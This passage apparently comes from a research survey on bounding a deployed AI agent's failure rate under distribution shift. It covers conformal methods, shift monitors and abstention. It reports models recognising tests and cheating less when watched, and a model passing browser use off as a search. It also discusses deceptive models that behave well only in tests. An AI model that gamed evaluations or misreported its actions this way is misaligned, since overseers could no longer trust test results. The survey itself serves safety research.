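The assumption of a capable optimizer is the hardest to judge. The theorem proves that a high-scoring policy exists close to the imitator, but training still has to find it. Reinforcement learning can't directly reward a model for exploiting an event that never occurs in training. But a model that plans well enough while it works could find such a policy by itself. The risk may be much lower without reinforcement learning. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects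 several arguments that a model trained only to imitate people would threaten human survival.

Readers have also questioned whether imitation is the part most likely to fail. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader argued that if past rewards are a good guide to reward in a new situation, past behavior is probably a good guide to normal behavior there. Another replied that goals apply to a wider range of situations than methods do, since we can recognize a won game of chess without being able to find the moves. If so, a tight KL limit would remove much of the benefit of a more capable successor.

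A developer who uses the predecessor as the base model avoids the problem that a model imitating people may act differently from them, but has tested the predecessor only on familiar tasks. A large divergence between the new model and its predecessor on a payment page would be a reason to look more closely, but the two could also act alike there and both be wrong.

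## What if the model can tell a test from real use?

In the earlier examples, the distribution shift was unrelated to the successor's weaknesses. Database tasks became more common, and the successor happened to be bad at them. A model that can recognize a test is a harder case, because it can behave well whenever it detects one and differently the rest of the time. Its failures then occur on the inputs missing from the testers' sample.

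### How far behavior can differ

Let t be the total variation distance between the distributions of test inputs and deployment inputs, where an input is everything the model sees, including its instructions, the files it opens and the results its tools return. A model can only respond to what it sees, so the rate of any given behavior can differ between testing and deployment by at most t. If the two distributions were identical, t would be zero, and the model would behave the same on average in both settings, no matter how capable or deceptive it was.

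This limit is usually far too pessimistic for ordinary shifts, such as the move to more database tasks. A model reaches it only if it behaves well on every input that is more likely in testing and badly on every input that is more likely in deployment. Ordinary bugs would almost never follow this pattern, but a model that behaves well only when it detects a test comes close. Even with t at 1%, such a successor could pass every test and misbehave on 10,000 of its million daily tasks.

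Small differences also add up over a long task. Suppose 1% of real messages contain some detail that never appears in a test. If messages are independent, about 40% of real 50-message runs contain at least one such detail, so t rises from 1% for single messages to about 40% for whole runs.

A judge's accuracy at sorting an even mix of test and real transcripts gives only a lower limit on t. The best possible judge is right (1 + t)/2 of the time, so if a judge's accuracy is a, t is at least 2a − 1. With 60% accuracy, t is at least 20%, and the developer's limit of 0.1% rises to at least 20.1%. A judge that does no better than chance gives no upper limit on t, because the successor may be a better judge.

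### Can a test ever match the real thing?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the i.i.d. case is very hard to achieve for a model with harmful goals of its own. Such a model has a reason to misbehave only when it can gain something by it, so moving from situations without that opportunity to situations with it is a basic shift in distribution. For example, a safe test of the payment agent uses a fake account, so the agent gains nothing by stealing from it. Hubinger therefore wants worst-case guarantees, because a catastrophe by definition can't be undone.

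The argument also requires that the model can tell a test from real use. If a fake payment page looked exactly like a real one, t would be zero and the model would treat both alike, whatever was at stake. So the disagreement is about whether testers can build fake opportunities that a very capable model can't distinguish from real ones.

The Alignment Research Center is more hopeful, because tests need to fool a deceptive model only occasionally. Even a model that identifies tests with extremely high accuracy will probably be wrong a small fraction of the time. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign model almost never takes one by accident, but a deceptive model takes one deliberately when it mistakes a test for a real opportunity. A rough estimate of how often a model takes catastrophic actions could therefore be enough to tell whether it is deceptive or benign.

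Suppose the successor mistakes one test in 10,000 for real use. The developer's 3,000 tests would probably contain no such mistake, and the developer would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing one. Much rarer mistakes would require the methods that estimate tail risk without waiting for a failure, and these don't yet work on large language models. The failure rate in tests would be evidence that something is badly wrong with the model, but it wouldn't predict the rate in real use, because a model that misbehaves in 0.01% of tests might do so at every real opportunity.

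The Alignment Research Center hopes to handle models that act harmfully only on an input the testers can't produce by building any information the model has about its future inputs into the estimate. It also describes a model that doesn't need to recognize a test, because it acts harmfully at random in one task in a million. That model has a 99.7% chance of passing 3,000 tests, and will then do harm about once a day. The inputs haven't shifted between testing and use, so the 0.1% limit is still valid, but it is far too loose when the harm would be catastrophic.

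Some researchers think "distribution shift" misdescribes the whole problem. They argue that the term explains little, because any harm that didn't occur in training counts as a shift by definition. On their view, the important change is in the model, which could stay in one environment throughout training and become capable enough to notice an option it had missed. Humans likewise developed, in their ancestral environment, the abilities that make them dangerous to other species, and changed their surroundings only afterward. One reply is that this is a reason to test the finished model, because an earlier version's good behavior doesn't guarantee that a later one will behave well.

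These descriptions are compatible. The distance t depends only on the inputs, so the limit holds for every model, but a weak model can't make use of most of the differences between a test and real use. A more capable successor can use more of them, even if the tests and customers stay the same. The predecessor's consistency between testing and deployment is therefore weak evidence that the successor will be consistent too.

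### Evidence that models recognize tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. From a list of 20 questions, they chose up to five for each model that best drew out its ability to tell the two apart. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

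In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check at OpenAI using real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.2 produced all the transcripts, and separate copies of it tried to identify the tests. These copies labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests. Most of the giveaways were obvious, such as exam-style questions.

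Both results imply a lower bound on t. If the AUROC is A, t is at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)). In the ChatGPT study, t is at least the difference between the two labelling rates.

| Comparison | Result | Floor on t |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests and public records of real use, weakest judges | AUROC 0.76 | 31% |
| The same, strongest judge | AUROC 0.89 | 53% |
| OpenAI's traditional tests and real ChatGPT use | At least 98.9% and 5.38% labelled as tests | 93.5% |

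The first two floors may be too high for a test of any single model, because many models wrote the real transcripts. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a real transcript explained 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. They also had to assume that the judges answered honestly, an assumption nobody has tested.

A model's written remarks about being tested are a poor guide to whether it can recognize a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked two successive Claude models after each interaction whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests, and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet Opus 4.5 raised the possibility unprompted in 11.0% of interactions, and Opus 4.6 did so in 2.3%. A developer who only searched the models' written reasoning for such remarks would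 have concluded that Opus 4.6 was less aware of being tested.

### Does recognition change behavior?

A model could recognize every test and still behave the same way in tests as in real use. The limit t would then be large even though the actual difference in behavior was zero, so experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect.

The clearest comparison is a small one from November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a test environment that tempts a model to cheat, and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Across a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the next most honest model, but it did cheat on an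 ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. peralice calls the work very tentative, but if the pattern holds, comparing the two models on honeypots alone would exaggerate how much Fable 5.2 had improved.

Anthropic's audits also connect awareness to behavior. For Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model reviewed readings of the model's internal activity during simulated scenarios. In 43% of transcripts, the judge found that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company published almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. A developer would need that information to correct the test results.

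Other evidence suggests smaller effects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being tested in about 6% of audit transcripts, mostly in the most extreme scenarios, but that awareness had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an experiment in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on open reasoning models' answers. But such remarks may not drive behavior. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) instead altered the internal activity associated with test awareness, which changed how safely open models behaved, though the size and direction of the change differed between models.

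A model can behave better in tests without intending to deceive anyone. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that when the model showed the same awareness in 2025, Anthropic suspected that recognizing a test made its ethical principles more salient to it. The evaluation group Apollo Research still couldn't rule out that awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception. Whatever the motive, the problem for a statistical limit is the same, because even a conscientious model that is extra careful in tests has a higher failure rate in deployment. Awareness can also raise the tested failure rate, if a model misbehaves because it thinks the test has no real consequences. So a developer can't assume they know whether the tested rate is too low or too high.

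Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that gave it a chance to commit blackmail or attempt murder, because the model so often recognized them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that METR, an evaluation group, named such awareness as its main concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6. METR rated itself "Uncertain" on the claim that the model could not be hiding misaligned goals.

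### Tests drawn from real usage

The natural way to reduce t is to build tests from real usage. Williams and colleagues did this for a problem almost identical to the developer's. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the model's successor write the next reply. A grader model labelled the replies, and they used the share of bad ones to forecast the rate after release. After release, they ran the same grader on the successor's real conversations to check the forecast.

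The copies of GPT-5.2 that had labelled nearly all traditional tests as tests gave that label to these simulated conversations at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. The floor on t from this judge is therefore at most 8.6%, compared with 93.5% for traditional tests. Reasoning about how the conversation would be monitored or graded was similarly rare in the simulated conversations, but appeared in 62% to 76% of transcripts from alignment tests.

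The forecasts were good, but not good enough to certify anything. Across 60 combinations of behavior and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a behavior's rate changed by at least half, the forecast direction was right 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming its predecessor's rates would continue. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

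To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo replies in conversations from its own deployment. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the test and production software. With a perfect copy of the production software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The model may not have noticed these differences, but they could still change its behavior.

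Agents are harder to test this way because their actions change files and accounts, and letting an untested successor change real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses for coding agents. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original records, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The result is encouraging, but a more capable successor might still notice a difference that this judge missed.

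Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 5. Judging by both its internal activity and its own realism ratings, the model could distinguish fully invented conversations from real ones. It was not reliably able to pick out audits that grew out of real coding sessions or ran in a real coding environment, though the results depended on the measure.

### What the replays leave out

Records of real use contain few of the situations that worry developers most. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates awareness that comes from an unrealistic environment from awareness that comes from the task itself. Suspicion caused by the task does no harm if deployment contains the same tasks in the same proportions, because the model will be just as suspicious there. But many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models, so a model given one has good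 reason to think it is a test.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes LURE, a method that replays a real agent session and adds a test request at the end. The history is genuine, but the testers still write the request that matters most.

The history can also differ from what the successor will see after release, because the predecessor wrote half of it, whereas the successor will be reading its own earlier replies. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations, and found that the original writer's identity still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed.

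Simulations can also miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues also left business accounts and conversations with attached files out of their ChatGPT forecasts, though these make up much of what an office agent handles. They caution that their results are not evidence that the forecasts would hold up after a sudden change in what models can do. Outside auditors who have only public data can expect larger errors. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. OpenAI reports that the WildChat forecasts were worst where usage had changed most, especially in technical and agentic work.

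The developer can make t zero by choosing which tasks to check only after the successor has finished them. If reviewers draw a random sample from a week of live tasks, the successor could not have known which ones they would pick. The rule of three then gives a valid limit for that week, provided the reviewers recognize failures. But any harm has already reached customers by then, and the limit doesn't cover the following week if the tasks change.

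## Can a guarantee hold while the world keeps changing?

Barber and Tibshirani note that none of the methods that reweight data apply when a shift may be large, sudden and unknown. If the developer soon learns whether each answer was right, the system can still adjust as its tasks change, but this gives a weaker guarantee, which limits the average rate of mistakes over the whole stream of tasks.

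### Adjusting after every mistake

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced this guarantee and a method that achieves it. The method builds ordinary conformal prediction sets, but after each round it changes the error rate used to build them. If α is the target and α_t is the rate used in round t, the update is

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of the adjustment.

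For the agent that lists likely folders for each document, with α = 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0095, which makes the next list longer. A correct list raises α_t by 0.0005, which makes the next one shorter, so one miss cancels out nineteen correct lists. If the successor is so overconfident that α_t has to fall from 5% to 1% to keep its actual miss rate at 5%, it will miss four more times during that adjustment than it would at a 5% miss rate.

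The proof that misses stay near the target has four steps:

1. When α_t is zero or less, the list contains all twelve folders and can't miss, so α_t can only rise.
2. One miss lowers α_t by less than γ, so α_t never falls below −γ.
3. If α_t starts at α, adding up T updates gives α_(T+1) = α + γ(αT − number of misses).
4. The left side is at least −γ, so the number of misses is at most αT + (α + γ)/γ.

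For 1,000 rounds, the limit is 50 + 6 = 56 misses, or 5.6%. For 100,000 rounds, it is 5.006%. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) states the one-sided bound used here. Gibbs and Candès state a looser two-sided bound, which gives a limit of 14.6% for 1,000 rounds.

None of the steps involves probability. The limit holds even if an opponent knows α_t and picks each document to cause a miss, because the agent can always fall back on listing every folder. An agent that has to act needs an equally safe fallback, such as handing the task to a person.

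A larger γ tightens the limit but makes the lists less stable. With γ = 0.05, the limit for 1,000 rounds is 52 misses, but two misses in a row can make the agent list every folder for nearly twenty rounds.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method by predicting how much stock prices would swing. The coverage target was 90%. With a fixed error rate, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell well below the target during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rate, coverage over two-year periods varied no more than it would if each day's interval had an independent 90% chance of being right.

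### Where the mistakes can fall

The bound limits how many mistakes the agent makes, but not when they happen or how serious they are. Suppose every twentieth document is a legal notice, and the agent's list leaves out the right folder for every notice but includes it for all the other documents. Over each set of twenty documents, α_t rises by 0.0005 nineteen times and falls by 0.0095 once, so it ends where it began. The miss rate is exactly 5%, so the agent can get every legal notice wrong forever without its lists growing longer over time.

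Mistakes can also come in a row, because the rule becomes less cautious after successes. If the first 945 lists are correct, α_t rises to 0.52. The next 55 lists can all be wrong before α_t reaches zero. That pattern satisfies the bound for 1,000 rounds even if the last 55 documents are the only important ones.

A developer can prevent such long runs by never letting α_t rise above 5%. The upper limit on misses still holds, and no more than six can occur in a row. But this doesn't help with the legal notices, because those misses are evenly spaced.

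The rule also needs feedback on each mistake before the next round. If labels arrive a day late, a system that handles a million tasks a day can get all of them wrong before α_t changes.

### Why no method can protect every round

Fang proves that, under unknown shifts, no method that always gives a bounded range of answers can keep the chance of a mistake low in every round. The method has to give its range before the true answer appears. For any history, there is another possible world with the same history in which the next answer almost certainly falls outside that range. The method gives the same range in both worlds because it has the same data in both. Even the current input can be the same, as when a court order changes the right response to a familiar request. A list that leaves out any of the twelve folders can fail in the same way.

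One bad round has little effect on a long average, so Fang instead limits the average true probability of a miss. That probability can be high even in a round where the system happened to be right. The method uses Gibbs and Candès's update rule, but adds a statistical margin to the number of misses and reserves enough of the error allowance to cover a complete surprise. With 95% confidence, the average since the start stays within the target at every moment, so the developer can check it at any time.

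To keep this guarantee, the system often has to abstain, which here means giving an unlimited range. With a 5% target, a method with this guarantee must almost always abstain for the first 19 rounds, since one certain miss would push the average above 5%. Fang's method, with the margin that gave the narrowest ranges in tests, abstains for about 310 rounds. With a 0.1% target, it would abstain for about 15,500 rounds.

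Fang simulated 10,000 rounds with two sudden shifts and a 5% target. The table shows the median, across 500 simulations, of the highest true miss rate that each average reached.

| Rounds in the average | Adaptive conformal inference | Fang's method | How often Fang's method abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All so far | 5.9% | 3.9% | 16% before the first shift, 3% after |
| Latest half | 6.7% | 2.5% | 46% before the first shift, 7% to 9% after |
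| Last 500 | 7.5% | 0.1% | 96% throughout |

The average over the last 500 rounds best reflects how the system is working now, but the method can guarantee that average only by almost never answering. This is because the margin for error in the running count grows with time, while the window stays the same length. Fang therefore recommends windows that grow faster than the square root of the time elapsed. With these windows, a bad week affects the average less the longer the system has been running.

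### Noticing a shift

A developer who can't prevent the first mistakes after a shift can still try to notice the shift quickly. Conformal test martingales do this by betting, much like the earlier test for new kinds of failure. The monitor gives each incoming task a score, such as the model's confidence, and computes p, the share of reference scores at or below that score. Without a shift, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

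As before, a gambler who turns $1 into $20 has shown a change at 95% confidence. Each round multiplies the money by

1 + η(p − 1/2)

The gambler chooses η before seeing p, and if there is no shift, no choice of η makes money on average. If a shift raised p to 0.8 in every round, a bet of η = 1 would earn 30% a round, and the gambler's total would pass $20 after 12 rounds.

The original version ranks each score against all earlier ones. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) points out that after a change, the new data join the comparison sample and make later data look less unusual. A fixed reference set avoids this problem, but it is only a sample, so the gambler pays a small charge on every bet to allow for its errors. These charges add up during a long quiet period, and the gambler has to win the money back after the shift.

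Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, measured the resulting delay. One such monitor took a median of 24 rounds to detect a shift that happened immediately, and 216 rounds when 4,000 normal rounds came first. Their own monitor divides the initial dollar among many gamblers who start in different rounds, so the one who starts just after the shift has lost nothing during the normal rounds. After 4,000 normal rounds, it detected 90% of shifts within 72 rounds, while the older monitor needed 245 rounds to detect the same share. Liu and colleagues also prove that if a monitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the shift, even if the exact shift to look for is known in advance.

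In that simulation, the shift raised every score by one standard deviation, but the new payment service would change only 1% of the agent's tasks. Even if every payment task scored higher than the whole reference set, the average p would rise only from 0.5 to 0.505. With 3,000 reference tasks, the simplest version of the charge is equivalent to about 0.025, five times that increase, so the gambler would lose money. The bet would make money only with more than about 74,000 reference tasks. A monitor that bets on extreme scores could do much better if payment pages get extreme scores.

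### Knowing whether the change did harm

Many distribution shifts are harmless, and some harmful ones leave the inputs unchanged. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) therefore tests whether a chosen measure of harm, such as the failure rate, has risen significantly. The test works for any form of shift, but it needs true labels for at least some tasks, though these can arrive later.

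Collecting enough labels takes time. Suppose the successor's failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm needs about 13,000 labelled tasks for a 90% chance of detecting the change. If reviewers label 3,000 tasks a day, labelling takes more than four days, and the successor causes over 4,000 extra failures in that time. Repeated checks would need still more labels.

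Priye and colleagues found similar delays in experiments on sorting user requests. Their monitor labelled 5% of traffic and checked for changes at 40 points. Within 2,000 probes, it detected only 11.3% of the conditional shifts that affected 2.5% of outcomes. They conclude that monitoring reacts too slowly to protect the requests a system has already handled.

Other methods try to use fewer labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements true labels with another model's predictions. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the labels with estimates of the model's errors. The alarm in this second method depends only on the inputs, so it can't detect a purely conditional shift, such as the court order to preserve log files.

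Without such estimates, someone has to find out whether each action was bad. If reviewers recognize only half of the agent's misses, adaptive conformal inference keeps the rate of recognized misses near 5% while the true rate is about 10%. Some harms, such as a leaked file, may not be discovered until months later. In a new situation, reviewers may not know what a bad action looks like.

### When retraining is enough

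Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Slow correction is good enough in such a situation, because only average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model matters.

Under this assumption, the developer doesn't have to anticipate surprises. When the payment service launches, the successor may handle it badly for a while, but the developer can train it on those tasks before the damage adds up. This works only if the model can't seize resources or corrupt its own training in the meantime.

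Christiano's formal goal is for the total shortfall, compared with a well-behaved model, to grow no faster than ρk√T. T is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest possible shortfall from one decision, and k is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect. Suppose we count a day's work as one decision and the developer retrains every night, so k is 1. Ignoring a constant factor, the total shortfall after 100 days is at most ten times that of the worst possible day. That is acceptable if the worst the agent can do in a day is misfile a lot of documents, but not if it can wipe every customer's database.

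Christiano chose this case to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from the problem of surprises. He presents it as easier than the full problem, and he agreed with a summary of his proposal that said the assumption is not expected to hold in practice. He also notes that the standard proofs don't cover neural networks, though he expects them to behave similarly. He writes that even in a low-stakes world, thousands of small changes that people don't understand could add up to a bad outcome.

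Bounds of this kind, called regret bounds, usually compare a system with the best model in some class. In a discussion of such bounds, one reader objected that they help only if the class contains a model that behaves well on future inputs. If no model that training can produce handles payment pages properly, the successor can match the best of them and still fail on every page. Christiano agreed that a separate argument is needed to show that a good enough model exists.

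The same reader pointed out that a system that has made 1,000 fewer mistakes than its bound allows could get the next 1,000 answers wrong without violating the bound. Christiano accepted this too. He added that a model trained for a while and then deployed could perform arbitrarily badly until it learns from corrective data, and that such learning is generally impossible after a catastrophic failure.

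### Harm that can't be undone

When mistakes are cheap to reverse, a developer can learn most of what matters from the average error rate. If each misfiled document costs $2 to correct, a thousand mistakes cost $2,000 no matter when they happen.

When harm is irreversible, even one mistake can be too many. Adaptive conformal inference limits misses to αT + 1 + α/γ, which is more than one however strict the target is, so it can't rule out a first miss. Suppose ten of the agent's million daily tasks give it a chance to destroy the only copy of a customer's records. A target of 0.1% allows about a thousand mistakes a day, so the agent could destroy records in all ten tasks. A target of one in a million still allows about one mistake a day. By Fang's argument, a better update rule can't remove this risk while the agent keeps giving definite answers in situations that may have changed.

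The developer can sometimes make the agent's mistakes reversible instead. If deleted files stay recoverable for thirty days and reviewers need five days to notice that wrongful deletions have doubled, the developer can stop the successor and restore the files. An average guarantee is useful there because it limits how much repair work the developer should expect. Restoring the files depends on someone noticing the harm within the thirty days. An agent can't take back a sent email or a leaked password, so protection against mistakes like these has to come before the agent acts.

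## Can abstaining or asking for help restore a guarantee?

A developer who can't prove that the successor behaves well on an unfamiliar payment page may still be able to prove that it will decline the task or pass it to a person instead of acting alone. The developer can't tell from tests whether the model handles new pages well or fails on all of them, but either model is acceptable if the system hands over every new page.

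The hard part is then recognizing which tasks are new. A system that hands over every task is safe but does no work, so a useful guarantee must limit both errors on the tasks the system accepts and refusals of tasks it could have handled.

### Refusing what the data don't settle

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind for classifiers given arbitrary new inputs, including inputs chosen by an adversary who has studied the classifier. Their simplest example is a rule that outputs yes for numbers inside some interval and no for all others.

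Suppose the agent is allowed to approve refunds only between two limits, which it must learn from past decisions. Staff approved refunds from $20 to $180 and refused ones of $12 and $240. The lower limit is then somewhere between $12 and $20, and the upper limit between $180 and $240. If the agent refers requests in those two gaps to staff and decides the rest itself, it can't make a mistake, whatever amounts customers request.

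The problem is harder if staff refused every refund in the records. The approved interval could then lie in any gap between two refused amounts, so an agent that handed over every uncertain request would hand over every new amount. The agent can instead collect a batch of new requests, hand over those in any gap that contains more than 20 of them, and refuse the rest. The approved interval fits inside a single gap, so the agent makes at most 20 errors per batch. With 3,000 past requests and 3,000 new ones from the same source, only about one batch in 700 has a gap with more than 20 new requests. The agent therefore almost never hands over familiar requests, but it does hand over the new ones if hundreds of customers suddenly ask for nearly the same unusual amount.

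The general algorithm starts with a rule that fits all the labelled examples. It then looks for another rule that also fits them but disagrees with the first on many of the new inputs, and rejects the inputs on which the two differ. It repeats this until no such rule disagrees with the first on more than a share ε of the new inputs, counting only the remaining ones. The correct rule also fits the labelled examples, so when the search stops, the first rule is wrong on at most that share. The algorithm never rejects a labelled example, so it rarely rejects fresh inputs from the same source.

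With n labelled examples, n new inputs and confidence 1 − δ, the error rate and the rejection rate for familiar inputs are each at most

√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

Here d is the VC dimension of the class of rules, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2. With 3,000 examples the limit is 13%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 110 million examples. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes no method can do much better, so a tenfold improvement takes about a hundred times as much data.

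Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a price on abstaining instead. If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs c, their method's expected cost per input is at most

c × total variation distance + (2d/n) log₂ 3n

The earlier limit based on total variation counted every payment task as a failure, whereas this one counts it as an abstention. If having a person handle a task costs a twentieth as much as an error, 10,000 payment tasks a day add at most the cost of 500 errors. For intervals, the second term falls below 0.1% with about 71,000 examples. However, the formula limits only the average cost and does not separately limit refusals of familiar tasks.

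Both results require the correct rule to belong to a class with limited VC dimension, and nobody knows of such a class that contains the right way to handle every office task. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if even the best rule in the class is wrong on 0.01% of inputs, a combined error and rejection rate of around 1% can be unavoidable. The correct rule must also stay the same, so neither result helps when a court order changes the right response to a familiar request.

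### One task at a time

An office agent usually can't wait to collect a batch of inputs before acting. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of ordinary i.i.d. inputs into which an adversary can insert any number of others. The learner may abstain on inserted inputs without penalty, but abstaining on an ordinary one counts against it. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, the total number of errors and wrongful abstentions grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs.

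A developer has a sample of ordinary tasks but doesn't know their exact distribution. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) removed the need to know it for every class with a finite VC dimension, but with a considerably weaker guarantee. Over T inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm makes at most T^(3a) errors and T^(1−a) wrongful abstentions, where the user picks a between 0 and 1/3. With a = 1/4, both limits are about 32,000 for a million inputs.

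Some tradeoff between errors and wrongful abstentions is unavoidable. Yu and Blanchard prove that even for a very simple class, and for any a between 0 and 1, some adversary forces the learner to make, on average, at least T^a/32 errors or at least T^(1−a)/2 wrongful abstentions over T tasks. A learner that averages less than one error over a million tasks must therefore average at least 15,625 wrongful abstentions in the worst case.

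The proof for general classes covers adversaries who choose their inputs in advance. For adversaries who react to the learner, it requires the class to have extra structure, as linear classifiers do. It also assumes that the learner sees the correct answer after each input, or at least after each one it answers. Learning from errors is acceptable for an agent that files documents, but not for one that can destroy the only copy of a customer's records.

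### When one mistake is too many

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. In the paper's model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of avoiding it over all T steps is the product of these probabilities. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

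Their first result is negative: an agent's worst-case regret approaches 100% unless it keeps asking for help at a steady rate forever. For example, suppose there are 10,000 kinds of task, each with one safe action out of two, and advice about one kind says nothing about the others. Each wrong action has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Over a million tasks, an agent that gets advice on 1,000 kinds and guesses on the rest takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while a mentor who knows every safe action is certain to avoid it.

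The positive result assumes that the mentor's behavior belongs to a known class of policies that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. Regret and the rate of asking then both go to zero as T grows. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the mentor's answer contradicts that policy, which limits the number of mistakes. It uses these weights to propose an action, then asks the mentor for help unless the mentor has already chosen that action in a similar situation. This check limits the harm from each mistake.

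The similarity check relies on the assumption, called local generalization, that applying the mentor's answer for one situation to another raises the chance of catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The agent doesn't need to know the constant, but it must be able to tell how far a new situation is from earlier ones. If it can, the guarantee covers the payment page even though nobody anticipated it, because the agent will find nothing similar in its history and ask the mentor.

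In this first model, the agent and the mentor face the same situations, but a real agent's actions affect which situations it faces next, sometimes permanently. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to such settings, with infinitely many possible situations and no resets. Their agent also has to be useful, and they prove that its average reward per step approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking goes to zero.

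The share of steps on which the AI asks a question can fall very slowly. If describing a situation takes m numbers, the upper bound on that share shrinks like T^(−1/(2m+2)) over T steps. Ignoring constants and counting each task as one step, the bound after a million tasks is 3% if m is 1, but 53% if m is 10. With m = 10, the bound would take 10^22 tasks to reach 10%, or about 27 trillion years at a million tasks a day. The actual share may be much lower than the bound, but describing an office task would also take far more than ten numbers.

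*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has a safe fallback but no mentor. At each step, the agent can do nothing, in which case it gets a reward of zero and learns nothing, or it can follow an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy is known to work in one familiar situation, and its reward can change only gradually with distance from that situation.

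An agent that always tries the policy on its first input can have infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. But if every input is far from the familiar one, even a cautious agent can't learn safely. The policy might earn 1 every time or cause a disaster, and the agent can find out which only by risking the disaster.

Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that acts only within a trusted distance of the familiar situation and stops wherever the evidence shows harm. Its average regret goes to zero when inputs are i.i.d., but the time needed grows exponentially with the number of features. An agent using it would never act on a payment page far from anything familiar.

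### Pessimistic agents and cautious imitators

An agent can also check whether any plausible model of the world predicts trouble, instead of measuring the distance between tasks. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that weights many models of the world by how well they have predicted events so far. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until they hold a share β of the total weight, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case value across those models. It defers to a mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, and may also defer if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

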